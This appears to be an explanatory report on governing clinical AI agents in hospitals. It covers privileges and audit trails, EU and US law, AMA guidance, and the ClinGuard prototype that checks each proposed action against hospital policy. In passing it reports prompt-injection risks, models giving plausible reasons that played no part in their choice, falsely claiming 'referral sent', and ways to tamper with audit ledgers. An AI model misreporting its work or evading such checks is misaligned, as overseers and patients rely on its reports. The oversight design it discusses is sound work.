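# Transparent and governable AI agents for hospitals and other high-stakes institutions

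## What a hospital needs to know about an agent before it can use one

An AI agent plans steps and carries them out with software tools, as well as answering questions. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and write language. In a hospital, the tools are mostly ones staff already use: the electronic health record (EHR), which holds patients' charts and sends doctors' orders to the pharmacy and laboratory, and the systems for booking, messaging and billing. Agents can now read a chart, draft an order, send a referral or renew a prescription. Before a hospital allows this, its staff need to know how they will find out what an agent did, limit what it can do and stop it.

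### From answers to actions

Hospitals have used computers to advise doctors for decades. Conventional decision support follows fixed rules. If a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes, a warning appears, and the doctor heeds or dismisses it. A chatbot is more flexible, but it also produces text for someone to read. If its paragraph about antibiotics is wrong, a doctor who notices can ignore it before it changes anything in the hospital.

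An agent asked to arrange follow-up for a shadow on a lung scan might open the radiologist's report, look up the hospital's guideline, search the clinic calendar, book a slot, send the referral and write a note in the chart. Each step builds on the result of the one before. Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical agents, names planning, tool use and adaptation to intermediate results as the features that go beyond conventional decision support. It treats human oversight as a deployment safeguard that someone has to build, rather than as one of these features.

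Researchers define "agent" differently. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: repeated steps in which earlier outputs shape later ones, calls to outside tools or databases, memory across steps, or several modules with delegated roles. By that definition, a program that searches a database for matching patients but cannot change any entry is an agent. The definition suits a survey of research, but it is more important for a hospital to know whether an agent has write-back permission, which lets outside software change the health record as well as read it.

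Suppose an agent that can edit medical records misreads an old letter and adds a penicillin allergy to a patient's chart. A month later, an emergency doctor picks a second-choice antibiotic because of it. The discharge summary carries the allergy to the family doctor, whose software starts to block penicillin too. Nobody has a reason to doubt the entry. A participant in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study on agents in health care, warned that if AI wrote patient histories straight into permanent records with no human check, then over enough patients the mistakes would severely affect lives. Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported experts' concern that a malicious outsider could use hidden instructions to steer an agent through a hospital's systems, and that agents with broad access could end up modifying doctors' orders.

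### How a hospital governs a newly hired doctor

Hospitals already have a procedure for letting a skilled clinician they don't know treat their patients, and nearly every part of it has a counterpart for an AI agent. The details here are from the United States, but most health systems have something similar.

A new doctor arrives at a hospital with a licence certifying general competence after examinations and supervised training. Agents have no equivalent yet, only a proposal. Eric Bressman and three co-authors published it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, and Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* reproduces their comparison. An AI system would first pass tests for each competence claimed for it, then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited health systems. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients,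 and with how much autonomy.

A licensed doctor also needs privileges from each hospital, which are permissions to give particular kinds of care there. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the medical staff examine a candidate's credentials and make a recommendation, and the hospital's governing body decides. NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), a summary by the association of staff who run this process, states that all care must come from, or follow the orders of, a practitioner working within their privileges. An agent's privileges would be a written list of tasks and patient groups, with a named clinician on whose authority it acts.

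The EHR can immediately block an agent's request if the agent's account lacks the permission, whereas a surgeon who exceeds a privilege faces consequences afterwards. Security specialists call the underlying principle least privilege, meaning that a person or program gets only the permissions its current task needs. Sean Kelly, chief medical officer of the security company Imprivata, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that let an agent do one task for a specified time.

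The hospital must then monitor the doctor's work for a period. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires this for every new privilege, even when the doctor has worked there for years. Its *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* guidance allows no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation. The hospital must define in advance its criteria, its monitoring plan, how it will decide the length of the period, and when an outside reviewer is required. It must also use data on the doctor's work in that hospital. When a doctor has few cases there, data from elsewhere may supplement the local data but may not replace them.

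A vendor's good results at another health system don't exempt an agent from local testing. The hospital would first run the agent in shadow mode, on real cases but without letting its output affect care, and then let it act under close watch. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the later stages "staged autonomy", in which an AI system's authority widens only as evidence accumulates, and only within defined uses and under continued supervision. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* adds that the limits should differ by task. An agent might look for missing laboratory tests automatically, wait for a clinician's confirmation before riskier actions, and immediately escalate some cases, which means handing them to a named person. An agent's autonomy level for each kind of task is how much it may do before a person must approve.

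Deciding when an agent counts as "new" is harder than deciding when a doctor does. A vendor can replace the agent's underlying language model with nothing on the screen to show it, and the agent may then handle the same chart differently. A hospital that took the Joint Commission's rule seriously would treat the agent as a new applicant after each replacement. Bressman et al. propose rerunning the tests once a year, which is not often enough if the model changes in between.

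A senior doctor countersigns a junior doctor's orders while the junior is learning. Similarly, an agent can prepare an order that a clinician must approve before it takes effect. Hospitals tend to try this safeguard first, but it becomes less reliable with heavy use. An agent can produce drafts faster than anyone can read them properly, and people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). When a clinician signs hundreds of drafts a day, a signature doesn't prove that they checked the order.

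Doctors also chart what they do, and the Joint Commission lists dated, timed and signed entries among the things a reviewer can count. The equivalent for an agent is an audit trail, a stored record of who or what did each thing, when and on what basis. The agent needs its own name in that record, because if it works under the login of the doctor who started it, a reviewer cannot tell the doctor's orders from the agent's.

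Under AdventHealth's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation* (2022), one American hospital's policy, a single untoward incident or an undesirable trend can trigger a focused review. Even without a trigger, the hospital screens everyone with privileges at least every eight months. The same triggers would work for an agent, but the review would need different evidence. A committee can ask a doctor to explain a decision from memory, but if it asked an agent, the reply would be new text generated after the event. The hospital must therefore already have on file whatever the committee will need, including the data the agent read and the version of the model.

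The last resort is suspension. According to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal register of actions against clinicians, this can mean reducing, restricting, suspending or revoking a privilege. NPDB's *Q&A* on reporting describes a surgeon who threw charts and instruments in the operating room. The chief of surgery suspended the surgeon's privileges at once, but only the authorised committee can make that decision final. If the suspension lasts more than 30 days, the hospital must report it even before it is final, so that other hospitals can learn of it.

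The same order should apply to an agent. One person on duty can stop it immediately, and the committee meets afterwards. Bressman and co-authors also propose a public database of models that have been disciplined. If a hospital stops an agent while it is changing a prescription, the old prescription may be cancelled and the new one not yet sent, so someone needs a list of unfinished work. A fault in an agent can also affect every ward at once, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

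### Transparency, governability and institutional practice

The controls on a new doctor serve different purposes, and an agent can meet some but fail others. An agent is transparent if staff, patients and reviewers can find out what it did, on what evidence, under which rule and for what stated reason. It is governable to the extent that an institution can set, check, change and withdraw its permissions. Institutional practice means the written policies, professional duties and working habits an organisation uses to decide who may do what, and how.

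A hospital may be able to see everything an agent does and still be unable to govern it. For example, an agent might renew prescriptions from the vendor's servers and log every step. On a Saturday, a pharmacist could see from the log that it is doubling the dose of a blood thinner, but the hospital has no way to turn the agent off, and the vendor's support desk is closed until Monday.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rank referrals to a heart clinic, and a manager can turn it off at any time. If the agent puts a patient with worsening chest pain near the bottom of the list and no one can find out why, the staff can't tell whether they should turn it off.

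Conflict with institutional practice is harder to spot. Suppose the written policy requires a call to the on-call doctor for every potassium result outside the normal range. Experienced nurses know that a high reading often comes from a damaged blood sample, so they look at the sample report first and repeat the test if in doubt. An agent that pages the doctor for every abnormal value follows the policy, but by midnight the doctor has stopped looking at the pager. McHugh and Higley (2026), in *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, use the adviser Stuart Winter-Tear's term "translation debt" for a related problem, in which executives believe they have automated a task when the work has moved into handling exceptions, reconciling records and supervising the software. Some ward habits are unsafe shortcuts, and a hospital may want an agent precisely because it will not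 take them. Before the agent starts, someone who knows the ward has to decide which habits it should follow.

Transparency covers three things that vendors and researchers often treat as one: a record of acts, links to evidence, and a stated reason. Suppose an agent pauses a patient's diabetes drug before a scan that uses contrast dye. The record contains the time, the account, the results the agent opened and the order it changed. The links connect the pause to Tuesday's kidney test and to the paragraph of hospital policy on contrast dye. The stated reason is a sentence such as "paused because kidney function is low".

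An agent's record of its actions, its links to supporting documents, and its stated reasons can each fail in a different way. A complete record may show an action that was carried out correctly but was the wrong one to take. A link can lead to a real document that does not support the action, and this will be noticed only if a person opens the document or a second program compares the two. Stated reasons are the hardest of the three to check, though the easiest to read, because a language model can write a plausible reason that played no part in its choice. A hospital that cannot get all three should insist on the record and the links before it asks for explanations.

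### Six questions to put to any agent

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that systems which carry out sequences of actions increase the need for bounded permissions, auditability, error recovery and escalation to people. These needs can be turned into questions and, with two more questions about change and proof, asked of a law, a prototype or a working product.

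1. What may the agent do, and on whose authority? A good answer names tasks, patients and a responsible person. "It assists clinicians" is not an answer.
2. Against which rules does the hospital check it? Some checks are deterministic rules, written in code, which always give the same verdict on the same input. Others rely on a second language model or on a person's judgement, and can vary.
3. What record does it leave? The record should let a stranger reconstruct a case months later.
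4. Who reviews it, and who can stop it? The reviewer needs time and competence, and the person with the switch has to be on duty when the agent is running.
5. How does the hospital handle changes and withdrawal? This covers new model versions, revised policies and the work left over when an agent goes.
6. What evidence comes from live care? A high score on stored cases shows that a design can work, which is all that a proof of concept offers. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, mapped 557 studies and found mostly public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels.

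### What hospitals use and refuse in late 2026

American hospitals have adopted AI quickly, mainly for writing and prediction. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers collected from 2,203 hospitals between April and October 2025. About 81% used some kind of AI. The most common use, at 73%, was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note, and 70% used AI to predict the course of inpatients' illness. Smaller shares used it to suggest billing codes (45%), write messages to patients (42%), draft discharge summaries (34%) or prepare requests for an insurer's approval (30%). The questionnaire did not distinguish tools that only draft a message from those that also send it, so these figures can't be used to count agents.

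Surveys that ask about agents disagree widely. McHugh and Higley cite a Microsoft study from December 2025 in which 3% of health-system leaders were actively deploying agents and about 75% were piloting or exploring them. Ten months later, Bettelheim reported a survey of 250 security and AI officials for Imprivata, in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Real growth and differing definitions of "agent" may each explain part of the gap, and Imprivata sells security products to such organisations. In the survey's most troubling result, 72% of respondents said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Individual clinicians also adopt tools on their own. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of AI in clinical documentation, cites a 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners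 in which one in four used generative chatbots at work, and 95% of those users had no professional training in them.

Hospitals hold back mainly when software would act on a patient or the permanent record without a person checking it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports that 75% of the leaders it surveyed rely on human validation of AI output, and that 12.5% had found the most value in fully autonomous AI. Every percentage it gives is a multiple of 12.5%, which suggests a very small sample. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* describes similar reluctance in its interviews, which extends to documentation and administrative work. One participant said, "we don't like autonomy here". In October 2026, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reported that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group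 in Boston, and at Reid Health were still ruling out some uses of AI altogether.

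## What laws and professional bodies require of clinical agents

Neither the European Union nor the United States Congress has passed a law about AI agents in hospitals, so hospitals and vendors must work from broader rules. The EU AI Act and American medical device law are binding, although the parts of the EU Act most relevant to these agents do not apply yet. Guidance from the Joint Commission and from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, is voluntary. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) calls the American rules a patchwork, most of which covers every sector without mentioning health care.

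### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most medical AI is in that class because of how device law regulates it. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's approval before sale. European device law requires such approval for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* concludes that the high-risk duties cover most AI-enabled medical devices. The Act also lists some uses that can make an agent high-risk even if it isn't a device, including the triage of emergency patients. An agent that only books appointments is normally not high-risk under either rule.

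The provider, the company that develops the system, has most of the duties. Under Article 9, it must keep identifying and reducing risks for as long as the system is in use. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how a dangerous situation arose. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits and explain how to read its logs. Article 14, on human oversight, is the most demanding for an agent's designers. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

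A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer" and has a shorter list of duties, set out in Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, suspend use if the system appears dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is short in medicine, where a dispute over a missed cancer can begin years after the appointment. A hospital can also become a provider without meaning to, by using a general-purpose model for a medical purpose that makes it high-risk. Article 25 then transfers the longer list of duties to the hospital.

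None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also changes the timetable for deployers, so the delay benefits hospitals as well as vendors.

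Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards, which turn legal duties into working procedures, before they had to comply. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission had first proposed that the duties apply only once such support was ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Legislators instead made the duties apply on those dates whether or not the support is ready.

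SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move. Article 50 requires a system that deals directly with people to make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement already applies to an agent that phones patients about their appointments. An agent that changes drug doses must satisfy European device law today, but the AI Act will not require it to keep a log until August 2028.

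### American device law

American law has no class of high-risk AI. What it requires of clinical software depends almost entirely on whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. By statute, a device is a product intended for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. The maker needs the FDA's permission before selling a device, unless its risk is low enough for an exemption.

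In 2016 Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition. Administrative programs for scheduling and billing are not devices. Neither is decision support, provided it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It advises a health professional, and not a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

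These conditions are law. The FDA's guidance on how it interprets them is not binding, and the agency relaxed it in January 2026. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A maker must normally make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works poorly for software that its maker expects to keep improving, so since 2022 the law has allowed a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic hospitals, says that under the agency's December 2024 guidance the maker can then update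 the device within the plan's limits without a new submission.

*Clinical Domain* also warns that a hospital that develops a predictive model and uses it in care may be operating an uncleared medical device, even if it never sells the model. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that connects a general language model to its health record and lets the model act.

### Why an agent fits the device test badly

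Whether medical device law covers a product depends first on what the product is for. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans has one fixed purpose, but a general agent with access to the EHR may book a scan, summarise a chart and suggest a diagnosis in one morning, depending on what staff ask. Its vendor can sell it as an administrative assistant, and a doctor can then give it a task that only a regulated medical device should do. The EU has the same problem because its device law also depends on the maker's stated purpose, and the AI Act's main route to high-risk status depends on that law.

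Dividing the agent into functions helps only a little. When a product has several functions, the FDA reviews those that make it a device and considers the others only for their effect on the device functions. In an agent, one model performs all the functions and chooses their order. For example, an agent might open a potassium result, compare it with a guideline and submit an order for a lower dose of a drug. Opening the result is record-keeping, the comparison can be exempt decision support, and transmitting the order is administration, but together they amount to treating a patient. The decision-support exemption also assumes that a professional reads the advice, which doesn't happen when an agent acts on its own recommendation.

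Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose classifying each pairing of a task with an action, in the workflow where it takes place, instead of the whole system. Their scale has five levels:

- A0: the software gives information.
- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action that a person must approve for that particular case.
- A3: it acts within set bounds, without approval of each case.
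- A4: it manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

For each pairing, a hospital would record what the software may do and under what conditions, much as it lists a surgeon's privileges. It would also write a safety case that links that authority to evidence from the place where the software runs and states the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions were not met, the hospital would withhold the action, move it down a level or suspend it.

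The scheme handles agents with many tasks better than device law does, but it requires more paperwork, since an agent with 30 tasks could need 30 or more entries. It has no legal force. Liu and Liu applied it to documented systems and invented scenarios, and they acknowledge that independent evaluators have not yet tested whether different people would assign the same level to the same action.

### The Joint Commission, CHAI and the AMA

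In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance for hospitals on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency towards patients, data security, continuing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. A hospital that followed the guidance would tell patients when AI directly affects their care, test a tool locally before use, and monitor it most closely where it influences clinical decisions.

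The guidance covers administrative tools as well as clinical ones, so it includes agents that device law does not regulate. But its elements apply to AI tools in general, and it sets no separate limits for software that takes actions.

The AMA's framework of October 2026 is the only one of the four instruments that deals specifically with agents. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), the framework's principle is that an agent performing clinical functions must have evidence behind it and must keep performing well. The framework also sets out four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations it may perform them, and who is accountable for what it does. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) describes these questions as a guide to liability and licensure.

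The AMA followed this on 29 October with a second framework. According to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026), it sets out how different parties should share responsibility for decisions, actions and failures that involve clinical AI. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes another of its policies, which seeks standards for how decision-support tools attribute their evidence. The AMA cannot compel hospitals or vendors to follow any of this, but its frameworks may still influence contracts and legislation, especially while Congress has none of its own.

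### One agent, three actions

Suppose an agent notices that a patient's kidney function has fallen and drafts a referral to a kidney specialist for the doctor to sign. After some months, the clinic lets it send such referrals itself, and later lets it lower the patient's dose of gabapentin, a nerve pain drug that builds up in the body when the kidneys work poorly.

| What the agent does | American device law | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Voluntary American guidance | Level on Liu and Liu's scale |
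|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the referral, and a doctor signs it | No device if the doctor had already decided to refer, or if the software meets all four decision-support conditions | High-risk if the suggestion makes it a device that needs outside approval; then risk management, logs, instructions and oversight | Local testing and monitoring; a defined task and an accountable person | A2 |
| Sends the referral itself | Unclear: sending a form is administrative, but deciding who needs a specialist may not be | The same duties; a person must be able to interrupt it | The same, with evidence that it can act safely in these situations | A3 |
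| Lowers the dose itself | Almost certainly a device, which needs the FDA's permission | High-risk, with the same duties; device law adds stricter review as the possible harm grows | The same, with the closest monitoring | A3 |

In the United States, the software that writes the draft can stay outside device law if the kidney results and the guideline are on the screen and the doctor has time to read them. If the doctor signs 200 drafts a day, the software meets the fourth condition formally but not in practice. Europe has no equivalent exemption, because a doctor's signature does not remove a device from the high-risk class.

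When an agent starts sending referrals instead of drafting them for a professional to review, the text may be identical, but no professional has reviewed the case, so the decision-support exemption becomes hard to claim. Errors also become harder to notice. An unnecessary referral wastes an appointment, but the specialist will probably point it out. If the agent wrongly decides that a patient doesn't need a referral, there is no draft for anyone to question.

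An agent that changes a patient's dose is treating the patient, and none of the American exemptions applies. State law on who may prescribe also applies. Under AMA policy, set out in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, AI cannot hold a physician's licence, and Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal operates under a state waiver.

Liu and Liu's scale puts sending a referral and lowering a dose at the same level, A3, though a wrong dose can do much more harm. The level indicates only whether a person approves each action, and the safety case should address how much harm the action could do. A hospital would misread the scale if it approved an agent for "all A3 actions" because its referrals had gone well.

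### Checks on single actions, and models that change

All four instruments call for evidence suited to the particular use and for someone to monitor the system after it goes live. None requires a person or program to check an agent's proposed action against the hospital's own rules before the action takes effect. The FDA examines a product before sale. The AI Act's logs help investigators after the action, and its oversight article requires only that a person be able to step in.

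The AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Article 14 generally forbids the user to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act does not require this double confirmation for drug orders.

Health-record vendors have begun to acknowledge the problem. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), writing for the vendors' association and a committee of physicians, argue in *Agentic AI in Healthcare* that hospitals must now govern the pathway an agent takes as well as its answer. In the kidney patient's case, an agent could reach the right dose after first opening the chart of another patient with the same name, and a review of the final order would miss the breach of privacy. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, from the same guide as *Clinical Domain*, adds that, compared with a clinician's misreading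 of advice, failures in systems that act are faster, harder to trace and more likely to spread before anyone notices. ClinGuard, a prototype that checks each proposed action against hospital policy, is one attempt to fill this gap.

The FDA's change plan and its counterpart in the AI Act both depend on the maker knowing what will change. Under the Act, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not trigger a new one. This is a problem for the many agents that run on a language model the vendor rents from another company. The vendor can promise to repeat a set of tests before it adopts the next version, but it cannot describe a model that does not exist yet. An FDA plan also covers only changes within the device's intended use, so the maker of a referral agent could not use one to add dose changes.

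An agent outside device law needs no change plan, and the hospital may learn of a new model only if its contract requires the vendor to disclose it. In Europe, the AI Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. It does not specify whether replacing the language model alone counts as such a change. A hospital buying an agent before August 2028 would do well to settle that question in the contract.

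### Are the duties too heavy or too light?

The main complaint in Europe is duplication. DLA Piper notes that device makers will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law, and demonstrate it. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* reports that during the negotiations, members of the European Parliament wanted lighter AI Act duties for products that other safety laws already cover. They partly succeeded. SRD Rechtsanwälte describes a new relief mechanism for particular sectors and a special arrangement for machinery, but medical devices remain high-risk products, with a later compliance date. The complaint is fair for risk management, which device law already requires, but weaker for event logs and automation bias, on which the AI Act is more specific.

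American critics more often find the rules too light. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bressman, who proposed licensing clinical AI, hoped for a more deliberate framework, particularly for generative and agentic AI. Bressman's colleague Bergman argued in the same interview for a federal statute, but thought it should override state laws only if it set a real federal standard. The AMA has also called for FDA oversight of generative AI that is proportionate to its risk and leaves room for innovation.

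The sharpest disagreement is over whether a doctor must approve each action an AI takes. A perspective article in the medical journal *JAMA*, described by Advisory Board (2026), argues that autonomous AI may soon outperform doctors working with AI, and that keeping a person in the loop can make results worse. If so, requiring a doctor's approval would harm patients. The AMA took the opposite position in August 2026, when it issued a framework insisting that doctors remain central to care, as covered in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026).

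Which side is right depends on how often doctors correct an agent's mistakes and how often they overrule it when it is right. The balance could differ between referrals and doses. Even if the *JAMA* paper is right about accuracy, its argument counts much more against approving every case than against Article 14's power to interrupt an agent. A hospital would still need that power if a faulty update reached an agent that usually outperforms its doctors.

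## ClinGuard: checking each proposed action against hospital policy

*ClinGuard* (October 2026) describes the design of a Duke University prototype that checks each action an agent proposes against the hospital's own policies before the action takes effect. Wu, Nagori and colleagues tested it on stored and synthetic patient records. One co-author, Robert Califf, is a former head of the FDA.

The prototype is for coordination, the work of getting a patient from one part of the health system to the next. Much of this work fails without anyone noticing. A clinic sends a referral and nobody confirms that it arrived, or a discharge waits for days because one form is missing. A language model can make this worse by writing "referral sent" when it has sent nothing. ClinGuard therefore never accepts the agent's own account as proof that a step happened. It treats each step as a transaction, a change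 from one defined state to another, with conditions to meet first and a definition of when the step is finished.

### The agent proposes, and a separate layer decides

A transaction starts with an event in the health record, such as a doctor's discharge order. ClinGuard gathers the patient data needed for that task and saves a fixed, timestamped copy. It also computes the copy's hash, a short string that changes if anything in the copy changes. All later checks use this copy, so a reviewer can see what data the system had at the time, and nobody can justify a proposal with a laboratory result that arrived later.

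The agent reads the frozen copy and writes a structured proposal, but it has no permission to carry anything out. A separate program, the sentinel, puts the proposal through five gates in a fixed order and stops at the first failure:

1. Scope and privacy: whether the agent's permissions cover this patient and this task.
2. Evidence: whether every claim in the proposal points to a source.
3. Policy: whether the step meets the requirements of the hospital and the insurer and avoids what they prohibit.
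4. Completeness: whether the proposal contains everything needed to carry it out, without contradictions.
5. Risk and owner: how much harm the step could do, who is responsible for it, and whether that person must sign.

The sentinel then returns one of four verdicts. "Approve" lets the action go ahead, "revise" sends it back to the agent with instructions, "veto" blocks a prohibited action, and "escalate" refers the case to a person.

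The gates apply deterministic rules, but the inputs to those rules can be uncertain. One sample rule treats a patient's circulation as unstable if mean blood pressure stays below 65 for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is on a drug that raises blood pressure, or if blood lactate is 4 or higher. The software can usually read these values directly from the record. When it can't, ClinGuard may use a small text classifier to infer the answer from a doctor's note. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.9, the default cutoff, ClinGuard treats the answer as unknown, which can never lead to approval. If the classifier misreads the note but its confidence meets the cutoff, the rule still uses the wrong answer.

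After an approval, the sentinel signs the hash of the exact action. A least-privilege connector, a small program for one kind of action, carries out an action only if its hash matches the signed one. If the agent changed the recipient of a referral after approval, the hashes would differ and the connector would not send the referral. High-risk clinical orders stay as drafts until a clinician signs them.

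ClinGuard authorises no changes if it cannot confirm the policy version or write to its ledger. This protects the health record, but a ClinGuard outage would delay every discharge that depends on it, so the ward needs a manual procedure ready.

### One discharge through the five gates

Wu and colleagues use the example of discharging a patient to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. A case manager normally assembles a packet of documents, checks what the insurer will pay for, sends the packet to several facilities and follows up with them for replies. The timings below are illustrative.

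At 14:02:11, a doctor orders the discharge. By 14:02:45, ClinGuard has frozen a copy of the relevant data, including the active prescriptions, the latest kidney test and the discharge documents. The agent proposes sending a referral packet.

At the first gate, the sentinel checks whether the agent is allowed to prepare nursing-facility referrals for this patient. When the agent looks up the requirements through an outside evidence service, privacy rules allow it to send the state, the care setting and the type of destination, but not the patient's name, date of birth, record number or contact details.

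The evidence gate requires a source for each claim. The agent has cited the hospital's procedure for nursing-facility referrals and an outside source stating that many facilities cannot give complex intravenous treatment. Both citations include a version and a retrieval time, so the proposal can proceed.

The referral fails at the policy gate because the patient's PASRR form is missing. American rules require this screening for serious mental illness and intellectual disability before many nursing-facility admissions. The sentinel records a pass for the policy on medication lists and a failure for version 2.1 of the policy on nursing-facility referrals, with the reason code for a missing PASRR form. It returns the verdict "revise", with an instruction to obtain the form and resubmit the packet. ClinGuard drafts a task for staff to complete the form and writes the episode to the ledger at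 14:03:10.

The published example ends there, but the design shows what would happen next. Attaching the form changes the patient's data, so ClinGuard must freeze a new copy and the agent must submit a new proposal. This time the packet could pass the first three gates and reach the completeness gate, where it would need a destination. The agent has considered two facilities and rejected both. One is closest to the family, but nobody has confirmed that it can care for this patient. The other can give intravenous antibiotics but is outside the insurer's network. Someone has to phone the first facility to find out whether it can care for the patient, because software checks can't establish that.

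If the facility confirms that it can take the patient, the last gate is the case manager's signature, because a person must always confirm the choice of facility. The connector would then send the packet, and ClinGuard would wait for an acknowledgement. If none arrived within four hours, it would alert the case manager.

### Policies with versions, owners and tests

Every policy in ClinGuard has an identifier, a version number, an accountable owner and a list of approvers. Before a rule can block anything, it must pass three sets of test cases: some that it must catch, some legitimate ones that it must let through, and some with too little information for a verdict. Each later version of the rule is also tested against stored transactions. If the new version blocks something the old one allowed, someone reviews the difference. If it allows something the old one blocked, a named person must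 approve it. This stricter requirement is sensible because a loosened rule can let a harmful action through.

Wards can adjust confidence cutoffs, time limits and reviewers within declared ranges. They cannot switch off the gates, accept claims without sources, turn an unresolved doubt into an approval, leave a verdict out of the ledger or run a pathway without an owner. To set a cutoff, the hospital would run ClinGuard in shadow mode on a few hundred transactions for each pathway and unit. Clinicians who did not write the pathway would then judge a sample of the verdicts.

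All this takes staff time, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ClinGuard can record the maintenance of its rules but cannot maintain them itself. Small mistakes in a rule also matter more when software applies the rule every time. In the sample pathway, a case counts as closed when a facility accepts or declines the patient. In the separate specification for measuring outcomes, it closes only when a facility accepts the patient or staff document an alternative. Under the first definition, ClinGuard could stop tracking a patient whom a facility has turned down and who still needs a bed. The MedDEx project addresses the task of turning written guidance into rules without such mistakes.

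### What the ledger can and cannot prove

For every transaction, ClinGuard stores a decision record with the evidence, the policies applied, the options rejected and the verdict. A short ledger entry contains hashes of the frozen data, the proposal, the sentinel's critique and the resulting action. It also lists the policy versions and the exact sentinel build used. The agent cannot write these entries, which come from the sentinel's side of the system.

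Each entry also stores the hash of the entry before it. In the notation of Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, slightly adapted, the rule is:

pₙ = H(eₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ₋₁ is the whole previous entry, H is the hash function, and pₙ is the value stored in entry n. Because each entry contains a hash of the one before it, each hash depends on all earlier entries. If someone alters entry 40, entry 41 still holds the hash of the original, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch.

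The chain does not stop anyone from making the change. An administrator who controls the ledger could alter entry 40 and recalculate entries 41 to 100 so that everything matches again. ClinGuard signs each entry, so the administrator would also need the signing key, but the same small team may control both the ledger and the key. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents that design genomes, points out that every shortened version of a valid chain is also valid, so a ledger missing its latest entries looks the same as one that never had them.

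ClinGuard requires the hospital to publish the latest hash regularly to a witness outside the operating team, use storage that permits no overwriting, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. If the witness holds the hash of entry 95 in a 100-entry log, nobody can change the first 95 entries unnoticed, but the last five are still exposed. Publishing more often leaves fewer entries exposed. However, Bindschaedler and colleagues note that once an attacker controls the machine, no chain can guarantee that new entries are true.

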